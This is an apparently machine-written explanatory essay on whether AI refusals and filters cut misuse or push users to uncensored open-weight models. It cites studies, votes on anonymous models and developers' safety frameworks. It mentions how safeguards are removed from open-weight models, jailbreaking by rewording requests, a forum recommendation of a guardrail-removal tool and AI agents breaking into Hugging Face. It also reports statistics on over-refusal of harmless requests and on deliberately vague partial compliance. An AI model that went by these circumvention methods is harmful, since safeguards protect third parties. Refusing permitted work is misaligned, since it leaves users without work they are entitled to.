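# Do refusals in AI models work, or do users move to uncensored ones?

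## What refusals and filters are, and what it means for users to move

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models restrict what people can do with them. A chatbot such as ChatGPT refuses to explain how to build a bomb. An image generator may draw naked bodies badly, or not at all, because its developer kept such pictures out of its training data. Critics say that people who run into these restrictions mostly switch to models without them, so the developer loses customers and prevents very little. Defenders answer that most people won't bother to switch.

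If a chatbot refuses to write a torture scene for a horror novel, the novelist can reword the request, try another company's chatbot, install a model at home or drop the scene. Someone who makes pictures at home with a free image model has an easier option if its developer releases a new version that no longer draws nudes, because they can keep using the old one. Users of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, could do this when its developer filtered the training pictures.

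### Four kinds of restriction

A refusal is a model's trained habit of declining a request. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the US broadcaster NPR, large numbers of workers teach the big companies' models when and how to refuse. Developers also write trick requests and train the model to resist them. Each company decides what its models should refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its policy in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can change by asking. The hard rules cover help with a bomb. Users can generally have the chatbot insult them if they ask, and they should get a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing.

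Models can also restrict an answer without refusing outright. For some categories of request, OpenAI (2025) calls for "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion helps as far as it safely can. This matters for counting who moves, because a person who gets a vaguer answer may never notice the restriction and so have no reason to look for another tool. Users also complain that models refuse innocent requests, while some harmful requests get through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

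A safety filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user, and blocks content it classifies as forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to attack.

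Training-data filtering happens much earlier. The developer removes material before training so that the model never learns to produce it well. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the files for outside developers to run and modify. It removed hacking-related material from the training data but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot had weakened the ability without eliminating it, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. This filtering costs money and makes mistakes, and the same text or picture can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another.

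The provider can also leave the model unchanged and set rules for its users, through usage policies, monitoring, closing the accounts of those who break the terms, and different treatment for minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes separate adult and teen experiences, which the company assigns with the help of age prediction. Account rules also affect people who are not seeking forbidden content. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that OpenAI twice banned a popular YouTuber who was using its model to help build his own. According to the email he showed, one ban was for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

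### What is left after a download

All four restrictions can work on a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The provider sees the requests, can change the filter quickly and can close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

Account and age rules don't apply to someone running a model on a home computer, because there is no account. Safety filters are nearly as easy to avoid. Some developers release a companion filter with an open-weight model, but it is a separate program, and whoever downloads the model decides whether to run it. Refusals remain because they are trained into the weights, but people can alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses. The altered version is called an uncensored model.

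10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Uploaders choose the "uncensored" label themselves, but it can be accurate. Golberg (2026), in *Test d'une IA non censurée*, ran a model with that label on a local machine and found that it readily cooperated with dangerous requests. Developers cannot take the files back after releasing them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

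A fine-tune is a version of a model made by training it further. The term here includes LoRAs, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. Most fine-tunes have nothing to do with forbidden content. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It describes how a hobbyist released a fine-tune along with the training method, after which other members donated computing power to make it in several sizes. People share uncensored models in the same way. PewDiePie's Ajax is a fine-tune of a small model by the Chinese company Alibaba, with the refusals removed, and he offers it as an everyday assistant for search, email and calendars.

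Training-data filtering holds up best. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter removed about 8% of the main training collection. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually give way within several hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated abilities.

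A filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering protects only against users who don't already have that information. Filtering also did not help in the same way against offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The result is also limited because the models were small and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

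The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can misuse image generators trained on nudity to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it counts data filtering as an effective measure against some unwanted abilities. But how well a filter holds up depends on how hard it is to get the missing material back. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research collection behind their biology tests, together with its questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Nude photographs, by contrast, are widely available. Hobbyists could therefore probably undo a nudity filter on an open-weight image model far more easily than a biology filter on a language model, so it would be a mistake to assume that the encouraging result for biology also holds for nudity.

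### Three claims that people run together

"Users will just move" can mean any of the following:

1. Some users move to another tool when they meet a restriction.
2. So many move that the total amount of restricted use, across all tools, does not fall.
3. The restriction makes matters worse than they would have been without it.

Displacement is restricted use that moves elsewhere instead of stopping. The three claims amount to saying that displacement exists, that it is complete, and that it does harm of its own. Each needs different evidence. A single example shows that some users move. Showing that total use has not fallen requires counting use on the old and new tools, before and after the restriction, and estimating what would have happened without it. Showing that matters are worse also requires a measure of harm.

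A simple example is Hugging Face, a lawful user with an urgent need that switched models within days of being blocked in July 2026. AI agents had broken into its systems (they later turned out to be OpenAI's, running in a cybersecurity evaluation), and its staff wanted AI help reading a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first tried leading hosted models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Staff then did the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

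Others drew a much larger conclusion from it, that restriction makes matters worse. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. The defenders did lose time, but the episode doesn't show that restriction makes matters worse overall, because nobody counted the attacks that the same guardrails had stopped or slowed elsewhere. Delangue also runs a business built on open models. In its own disclosure, his company is more careful and calls the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

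Another argument for the same pessimistic claim does not depend on defenders. When someone switches from a hosted model to one at home, the provider can no longer monitor them, so nobody is in a position to notice if they mean harm. Members of r/LocalLLaMA make a related argument about bans on open models, that if well-known sites remove the files, people will get them from less trustworthy ones. These arguments are plausible, but they need numbers. If nine people in ten stop and the tenth moves where the provider can't see them, whether refusals help overall depends on how useful the monitoring was.

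Some forum members also believe that displacement is complete. Lee and colleagues report that these members think bad actors will always exist, whatever models are available, so rules against them are futile. That does not follow, because a restriction can reduce harm even if some people still intend it. Researchers are less certain either way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond what closed ones already pose.

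A developer can lose customers because of refusals without those customers moving to another model. If a customer meets a refusal and stops using AI for that purpose, the developer loses business, but the restriction has had its intended effect. A loss of users therefore doesn't show that refusals prevent nothing.

### Who meets the restriction, and where they can go

Casual users ask for something out of curiosity or convenience. They are held back by friction, which is the time, skill, money or risk it takes to get around a restriction. Even enthusiasts complain of it. One forum member quoted by Lee and colleagues called installing a local model "a usability nightmare", and others found open models weaker in general ability and in languages other than English. But friction has been falling. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access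 and a $400 laptop can now do work that once took a senior data scientist. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so users who move give up less capability than before.

Committed lawful users have an ongoing reason to want what the restriction blocks. They include novelists, adults who write erotic role-play, and security researchers whose everyday work looks like an attack. Some object on principle. Members of r/LocalLLaMA described the filters on commercial models as "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals, objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Committed users will put up with inconvenience that stops casual users, so they probably make up a larger share of the people who move than of the people who encounter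 the restriction.

The forum is still a poor source for estimating how many people refusals drive away. Lee and colleagues closely read 134 of more than 50,000 posts from between March 2023 and January 2025, along with 2,270 comments. Most of the people they studied were already interested in local models, and people who gave up after a refusal do not post there. Restrictions were also only one of several motives. Members wanted privacy, including one who used a model in therapy work, and software that did not change without notice. One calculated that a job costing $400 through the cheapest commercial service took $20 of electricity at home, while another estimated that a home machine would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Downloading an open model is therefore weak evidence that a user had met a refusal.

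Restrictions are aimed chiefly at people who mean harm, but the evidence about this group is the thinnest. NPR's story relays a claim from a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user wanted a way around a model's guardrails for scam calls and another recommended a tool for removing them. The evidence is firmer for AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, which Bengio and colleagues report are now most commonly made with modified open-weight image models. People with strong motives may still lack the skills to switch, and a would-be fraudster who cannot get a local model working is, for this purpose, much like a casual user.

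The groups overlap, and the same person may belong to different ones on different days. A model usually cannot tell them apart. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. A refusal therefore applies to everyone who types similar words, and its effect is an average over people who respond very differently.

Someone who meets a restriction can move to another hosted service with looser rules, where a provider still sees the requests and can close the account. They can move to an uncensored model, where no one sees the requests, or to an ordinary open-weight model that happens to be more permissive, as Hugging Face did with Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2. They can stay and try a jailbreak, which means wording or splitting up a request so that the same model complies. If that works, the restriction has failed even though the user hasn't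 moved. They can also give up or, if the model is downloadable, stay with an older version.

These destinations leave different amounts of evidence. Hosted providers have logs but seldom publish them. Open-weight models leave download counts, but they run offline, and their developers cannot see what people ask. Users who give up leave almost no record, so anyone who studies only the places people went will tend to overestimate the share of users who moved.

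## How much moving would cancel a restriction: the theory

Suppose a popular hosted model starts refusing some kind of request. Some people reword the request until it works and carry on. Call the share of the earlier use that continues this way c. A share d moves to another tool, and the rest stops. People who move may use the new tool more than they used the old one, or less, so let k be their new use divided by their old use. Then

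remaining use = c + d × k

where 1 means that there is as much restricted use as before. The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the sum behaves.

| c (gets round the refusal) | d (moves elsewhere) | k (new use ÷ old use) | Use that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 130% |

With c at 0.1, if a fifth of the use moves and the movers keep their old rate of use, the restriction has removed 70% of the use. If they triple their use, it has removed only 30%. At 100% displacement the restriction has removed nothing, and above that it has backfired by increasing total use. The break-even value of k is (1 − c) / d. With c still at 0.1, movers who accounted for a tenth of the old use would have to use nine times as much as before to cancel the restriction. If they accounted for half of it, 1.8 times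 as much would be enough.

There are reasons to expect k to be above 1. Hosted services charge money, cap usage and can close accounts, while a model on a home computer has none of these limits once installed. Most of the effort of moving comes at the start, so it may keep many people from moving but do little to limit use by those who have moved. However, a home model may be slower or worse, and some people will install one, try it briefly and stop.

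The shares c and d are shares of use, not of people. Suppose 90 people each make one restricted request a month and ten enthusiasts each make 21, for a total of 300. If only the enthusiasts move, the 10% of people who moved would account for 70% of the use. They could then cancel the restriction by raising their use by less than half. So a survey in which one refused user in ten had switched would not show that the restriction worked.

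The formula also covers only use that began on the restricted model. If that model hosted 60% of all restricted use, a restriction that removes 70% of its share would cut the total by 42%. If it hosted 5%, the total would fall by 3.5%, which would be hard to notice. Uses may also differ in harm. If a request does twice as much damage where no provider can see it, d × k has to be doubled.

Counting uses works well for harms that add up with each use, such as abusive images, but less well for rare disasters. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and each would have a one in a thousand chance of succeeding if they got it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If 70 give up, it falls to about 3%, roughly in proportion to the fall in use. But the 30 who persist are probably the most capable, so the real reduction would be smaller.

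### What the restriction costs

A restriction also stops people who meant no harm. Suppose a safety filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful (these numbers are also invented). Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Displacement makes this trade-off worse. If we combine the table's first row with the filter, and c now includes the requests that the filter misses, 100 of the 1,000 harmful uses continue, 200 move and 700 stop. The developer blocks about 14 innocent requests for each harmful use prevented. If the movers triple their use, the net reduction in harmful uses falls to 300, and the developer blocks about 33 innocent requests for each one prevented. With complete displacement, the filter still blocks innocent requests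 but doesn't reduce harmful use.

The harm done by a wrongful refusal varies a great deal. Sometimes the user only has to spend a minute rewording a question, but some work is impossible with the restriction in place. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of researchers who simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech. They needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. Sexual images raise a similar difficulty. As Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make a consensual picture as to make an abusive one, so a developer who filters out nudity removes the ability to make either.

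Other users leave altogether. Someone who makes 100 requests a month and meets two refusals may cancel the subscription, in which case the developer also loses the other 98 requests. That loss can be large even when the formula gives a low figure for remaining use. Removing an ability from the model can cost the developer even more. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding skills are valuable to lawful customers as well as useful to attackers, so limiting them works against the developer's commercial aims.

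### Marginal risk

How many people move depends on what else is available. Kapoor and colleagues approach this through marginal risk, the risk a tool adds beyond what people could already do with other technology, such as web search or closed models. They wrote about open-weight models, but we can similarly ask how much a refusal prevents when people can still use other tools.

Their test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, estimates how much of it there was before the tool, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then gives evidence that the tool adds to the threat, judges how easily new defences could cope, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the studies may still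 be right, but on their own the studies do not show that open-weight models added to the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model. They made that judgement in February 2024, on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The judgement looks shakier now. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI concluded in 2026 that a coming system called Astra may have reached its critical threshold for hacking ability, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on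 another unreleased OpenAI model. Neither was an open-weight model, but open-weight models are not far behind.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for NCII, sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open-weight image models made it possible to fine-tune a model to depict one particular person, and others with no special skill could then use it. Because the models run on a laptop or a phone, Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them from spreading, but they think it is feasible to remove the fine-tunes aimed at particular people.

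Marginal risk roughly predicts d. If a chatbot refuses to explain something that is on Wikipedia, nearly everyone who wants it will find it there, so the refusal prevents almost nothing. If the tool adds a lot and no equivalent is available, people give up or use something worse. But people often don't bother with methods they could use. Few learned Photoshop, for example, though anyone could have. Counting every existing method in the baseline, however tedious, therefore understates what an easy tool adds.

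The choice of baseline also matters because small increases add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises some risk by 5% over the one before. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the risk by 63%. A fixed baseline avoids this. In its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose threshold for novel weapons includes a comparison with the best AI models of 2023.

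Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't be used to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, or to assess dangers nobody has thought of. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe just because they are closed, since people get round those models' safeguards too. This means that c in the formula is rarely zero.

### "The cat is out of the bag"

Kamachee and colleagues give this name to an argument they reject, that one company's precautions are worth little if another company releases a tool without them. According to this argument, the next developer has little reason to take precautions, because open-weight video generators that people use for sexual content, such as Alibaba's Wan, are already on thousands of hard drives.

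The history of image generators seems to support the argument. In April 2022 OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. It filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, filtered prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights and ineffective safeguards, and such images multiplied even though OpenAI's restrictions still worked on its own model.

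But little of this growth was displacement. Most of it probably came from people who had never tried to make such images with DALL-E 2 and started because a free tool made it easy. The formula leaves out use that a rival's release creates. The episode shows that one developer's restraint cannot hold down the total if a rival releases a tool of similar quality without limits. It also shows how much the rival's decision mattered. Kamachee and colleagues trace most of the abuse to a few models, so the developer of each one controls a large part of the total.

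Their reply to the argument rests partly on friction. They argue that barriers determined people can cross still stop many others, and they point to online piracy, where making illegal copies harder to find moved some people to legal ones. In the formula, friction lowers d. The friction argument is good, but they support it with an analogy and don't count would-be offenders who gave up.

They add that many of the people who make these images are minors with little technical skill. Suppose half the use comes from these teenagers and half from committed adults, that c is 0.1 for both, and that d is 0.1 for the teenagers and 0.8 for the adults. With k at 1, the restriction removes 80% of the teenagers' use and 10% of the adults', or 45% overall. Most of the benefit goes to people targeted by schoolmates, and the victims of committed abusers gain almost nothing. These invented figures assume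 that the unrestricted tool is hard to use, but Kamachee and colleagues also describe dozens of "nudifier" apps that let people without technical skills produce an image in minutes. Once somebody has packaged the model as an app, a teenager's d may not be much lower than anyone else's. The friction argument therefore depends on restrictions reaching the apps as well as the models.

Another part of the reply is that the first widely available version of a technology shapes what users expect and what hobbyists build on it. LAION, the picture collection used to train Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers reported in December 2023 that it contained child sexual abuse material, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had already trained models on the original, and people still use those models. This is a persuasive reason to be careful with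 a first release, but a much weaker reason for restraint afterwards. Once a permissive version has become the standard, people who dislike the restricted one can stay where they are, as many Stable Diffusion users did when Stability AI filtered its next version. Kapoor and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect people to go on misusing the models already released, however good the safeguards on future ones.

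Kamachee and colleagues also list benefits that don't depend on whether users move to other models. A filtered model is less likely to produce explicit pictures for people who never asked for them, and those people have no reason to switch models to get them. Safeguards also make it easier to show intent in law, since a person who has deliberately disabled one can hardly claim to have acted by mistake.

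The argument holds in full only if c + d × k is close to 1 or the developer's share of total use is tiny, and either can happen. A small company that adds a nudity filter to one more image model, when several popular ones have none, probably changes very little. A restriction has more effect in a product that hundreds of millions of people open by default, because most of them have no other tool installed.

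### When a rival doesn't follow

Developers can have a reason to drop a restriction even when it works. Suppose two companies have 50 customers each and 10 units of restricted use on each model, for a total of 20 with no restrictions. If one company restricts its model alone, with c at 0.1, d at 0.2 and k at 1, its 10 units shrink to 3 and the total falls to 13, but ten annoyed customers go to the rival. If both restrict, neither company gains customers at the other's expense, and the movers lose their most convenient destination. If that lowers d to 0.1, the total drops to 4.

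In this invented market, a restriction does some good if one company adopts it, but that company loses business. If both adopt it, it does more good and they lose less business. Each company is still tempted to relax its restriction. If one does, people may conclude that the restriction was futile, when the company may only have been losing business. A developer may as well drop a restriction that prevents nothing, but if the restriction works and drives customers away, a common rule would help.

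Developers' published safety frameworks contain versions of both arguments. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks deal with catastrophic harms, so their clauses about rivals do not determine whether a chatbot will write erotica.

OpenAI's clause is the more explicit. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI considers what it would do if another leading developer released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this had happened, and only if:

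- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it announces the change publicly
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk in effect requires that the rival's release has already cancelled all or nearly all of the safeguard's effect, so that c + d × k is close to 1 for the harm in question. If the release has cancelled only half of it, relaxing the safeguard would add risk and the clause would not apply. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, on the advice of an internal safety group. It would have to estimate how many dangerous users had moved, and those are the users outsiders know least about. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival does at least prevent two companies with the same clause from taking turns to undercut each other.

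When OpenAI's safety group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A permissive rival can therefore influence the judgement without OpenAI formally lowering its standard.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change. OpenAI described changes towards stricter safeguards and closer monitoring. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has an absolute standard alongside this relative one. Under that standard, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection.

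Anthropic changed its policy more sweepingly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original version as a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

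In the version of the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen. Its reasoning goes well beyond displaced users to which companies remain at the frontier, which the formula does not account for.

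The change to refusals and filters was narrower than the headlines suggested. Anthropic still commits, whatever its rivals do, to keeping its filters against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. The full set of protections it thinks advanced AI needs is now its recommendation for the whole industry.

If Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little, it also promises to publish what it knows of its competitors' abilities and safeguards and how that affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay its own work until it meets the required standard if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or has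 strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures.

In November 2026, its chief executive put more weight on each developer's choices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. That is true of any one system, but the total amount of misuse also depends on how many would-be attackers could switch to another system and whether that system is as good.

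## How people react when a model refuses: experiments and user votes

Most studies of refused users measure how much people disliked the refusal, not how many got around it or moved to another tool, which is harder to measure. A few studies from 2026 also look at what people typed next.

### Votes between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and either votes for one or calls a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses 49,938 of these comparisons to measure how a refusal affects a model's chance of winning. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and ran it on the whole collection. The labels separate ethical refusals, where the model declines because of safety, law or decency, from technical refusals, where it is unable to do the task (for example, because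 it has no access to today's gold price). They also separate refusals from disclaimers, where the model adds a warning but still attempts an answer.

| Kind of answer | Won | Tied | Lost | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
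| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and the length and relevance of their answers. Voters apparently dislike being told that a model won't answer more than being told that it can't. Many of the ties are probably contests in which both models refused. Disclaimers did much better than refusals, so voters will accept a warning if they also get an answer.

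A vote against a model that refuses is weak evidence that the user would stop using it. The voter sees a rival answer on the same screen and can choose it without the effort that keeps people from switching models in ordinary life. The site also attracts people who enjoy testing models, and some of them type forbidden requests just to see what happens.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, later called LMArena, to estimate each AI model's market share under different refusal policies. They fitted a statistical model of when people make risky requests and which answer they then prefer. Proprietary models refuse more but keep the larger shares because their answers are better, while their refusals let weaker open models compete for the risky prompts.

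This displacement is limited, since the strict models mainly lose requests their developers didn't want. Kireyev and Vitorino also warn that one refusal policy for every model could concentrate the market further in favour of the proprietary companies, even though it would stop rivals from winning users by refusing less. However, their market shares are based on votes, and a voter who preferred the open model's answer would still have to find that model and start using it.

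### How the wording changes the reaction

In an early experiment with about 105 participants, presented at a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Joel Wester and colleagues tested different ways for a model to deny a request. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants found brief denials without a reason especially frustrating, and reacted better to denials that gave more information or pointed them elsewhere.

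Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of answers on 480 paid participants in the United States. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots, which gave 3,840 ratings in all. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a purpose for the participant to act out. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a group of people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of answer:

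- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of related, safer information
- partial compliance, which gives general information on the subject, leaves out anything specific and never mentions refusing.

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales, including helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. They liked the full answer best whatever purpose they were acting out. Flat refusals did worst, and partial compliance lowered the favourable ratings less than half as much. Overall, the purpose had almost no effect on the ratings, while a match between the answer and the participant's expectations had the largest effect. But refusals hurt ratings more when the participant was playing someone with a harmful purpose, even though that person had less reason to complain.

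Partial compliance might therefore lead fewer users to switch models, since it can go unnoticed, but it is less honest. Zheng and colleagues define it as deliberately vague, and a user with a good reason for asking may take a poor answer for the best one available. It would also do little to stop someone who needs the missing specifics from switching. Nobody in the experiment needed them, because the participants were acting, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in role. Their ratings of "willingness to use again" are weak evidence of how people who want the forbidden answer would react.

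To study repeated refusals, Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 answers each from an AI system that never, seldom or often refused. The refusals were for lack of information ("I'm unable to answer that question"), so they correspond to Pasch's technical refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but made no difference when they were frequent. Refusing also didn't lead participants to consider the system's other answers more accurate than those of a system that always answered. If this carries over to ethical refusals, explanations will do little for a novelist who is refused every few minutes.

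Models may be moving towards the responses people prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models of the time seldom used partial compliance, and that reward models (programs that score answers during training) often ranked it last. By August 2026, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models offered an alternative or changed the subject in 55% of cases and went ahead with a safer alternative in 39%. They also often judged the request unacceptable, and rarely apologised or showed sympathy. The two studies sort answers differently, so comparing them can only suggest a change. Pasch's votes support the same advice. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer (by 9 points for each standard deviation of length) and slightly more often when they stayed close to the subject of the prompt.

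### Refusals that people accept

Some users want the restriction, or come to accept it. In Pasch's data, refusals of prompts flagged by an automated moderation tool won 11% of contests, compared with 7% for other refusals, and refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15%. Voters still usually preferred an answer. Refusals of sexual or violent prompts won only 5%. Pasch notes that views of such material vary by culture and that stricter rules may be legitimate where children use the service.

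A study led by Lan Gao examined more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. According to the University of Chicago, where Gao works, users generally reported with relief that the tools blocked plainly malicious material effectively, but complained when they blocked harmless creative work. App reviews are more negative. In its discussion of moderation, *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) reports that 23% of users were frustrated because censorship kept them from writing mature or violent stories, while 6% thought that moderation let too much through. People who are content with a filter have little reason to write a review about it, so opinion is probably less lopsided than these figures suggest.

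Users may also come to approve of a refusal later. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated a set of refusals at 4.07 on average and the users at 3.64, both close to neutral. Taken together, the two groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. One user had been angry and sad at the time but said that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". Another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor. Most of the professionals interviewed supported sending people to human help because they could not predict how someone in distress would react to a chatbot's response.

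The sample is small, and Tang and colleagues took the refusals from news reports and Reddit, where most of the experiences described are bad. They also left out romantic and sexual role-play, the main point of conflict for users of companion apps.

None of these studies includes parents or employers. A school or company that buys a chatbot chooses for other people and may prefer the product that refuses more. Votes by individual users can't measure that demand, so they probably exaggerate how much business a developer that sells mainly to institutions would lose by restricting its model.

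### Refusals of harmless requests

In Pasch's data, 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals made up just under 2% of all the answers on the site. Some of them were justified, since the tool misses some harmful requests.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 275,635 story requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The models refused 23% of the explicit requests (those with sexual, fetish or body-humour content) and 1.9% of the others. Explicit requests made up 43.5% of the total and accounted for roughly nine in ten of the refusals. A writer who made 50 non-explicit requests would on average have had one refused.

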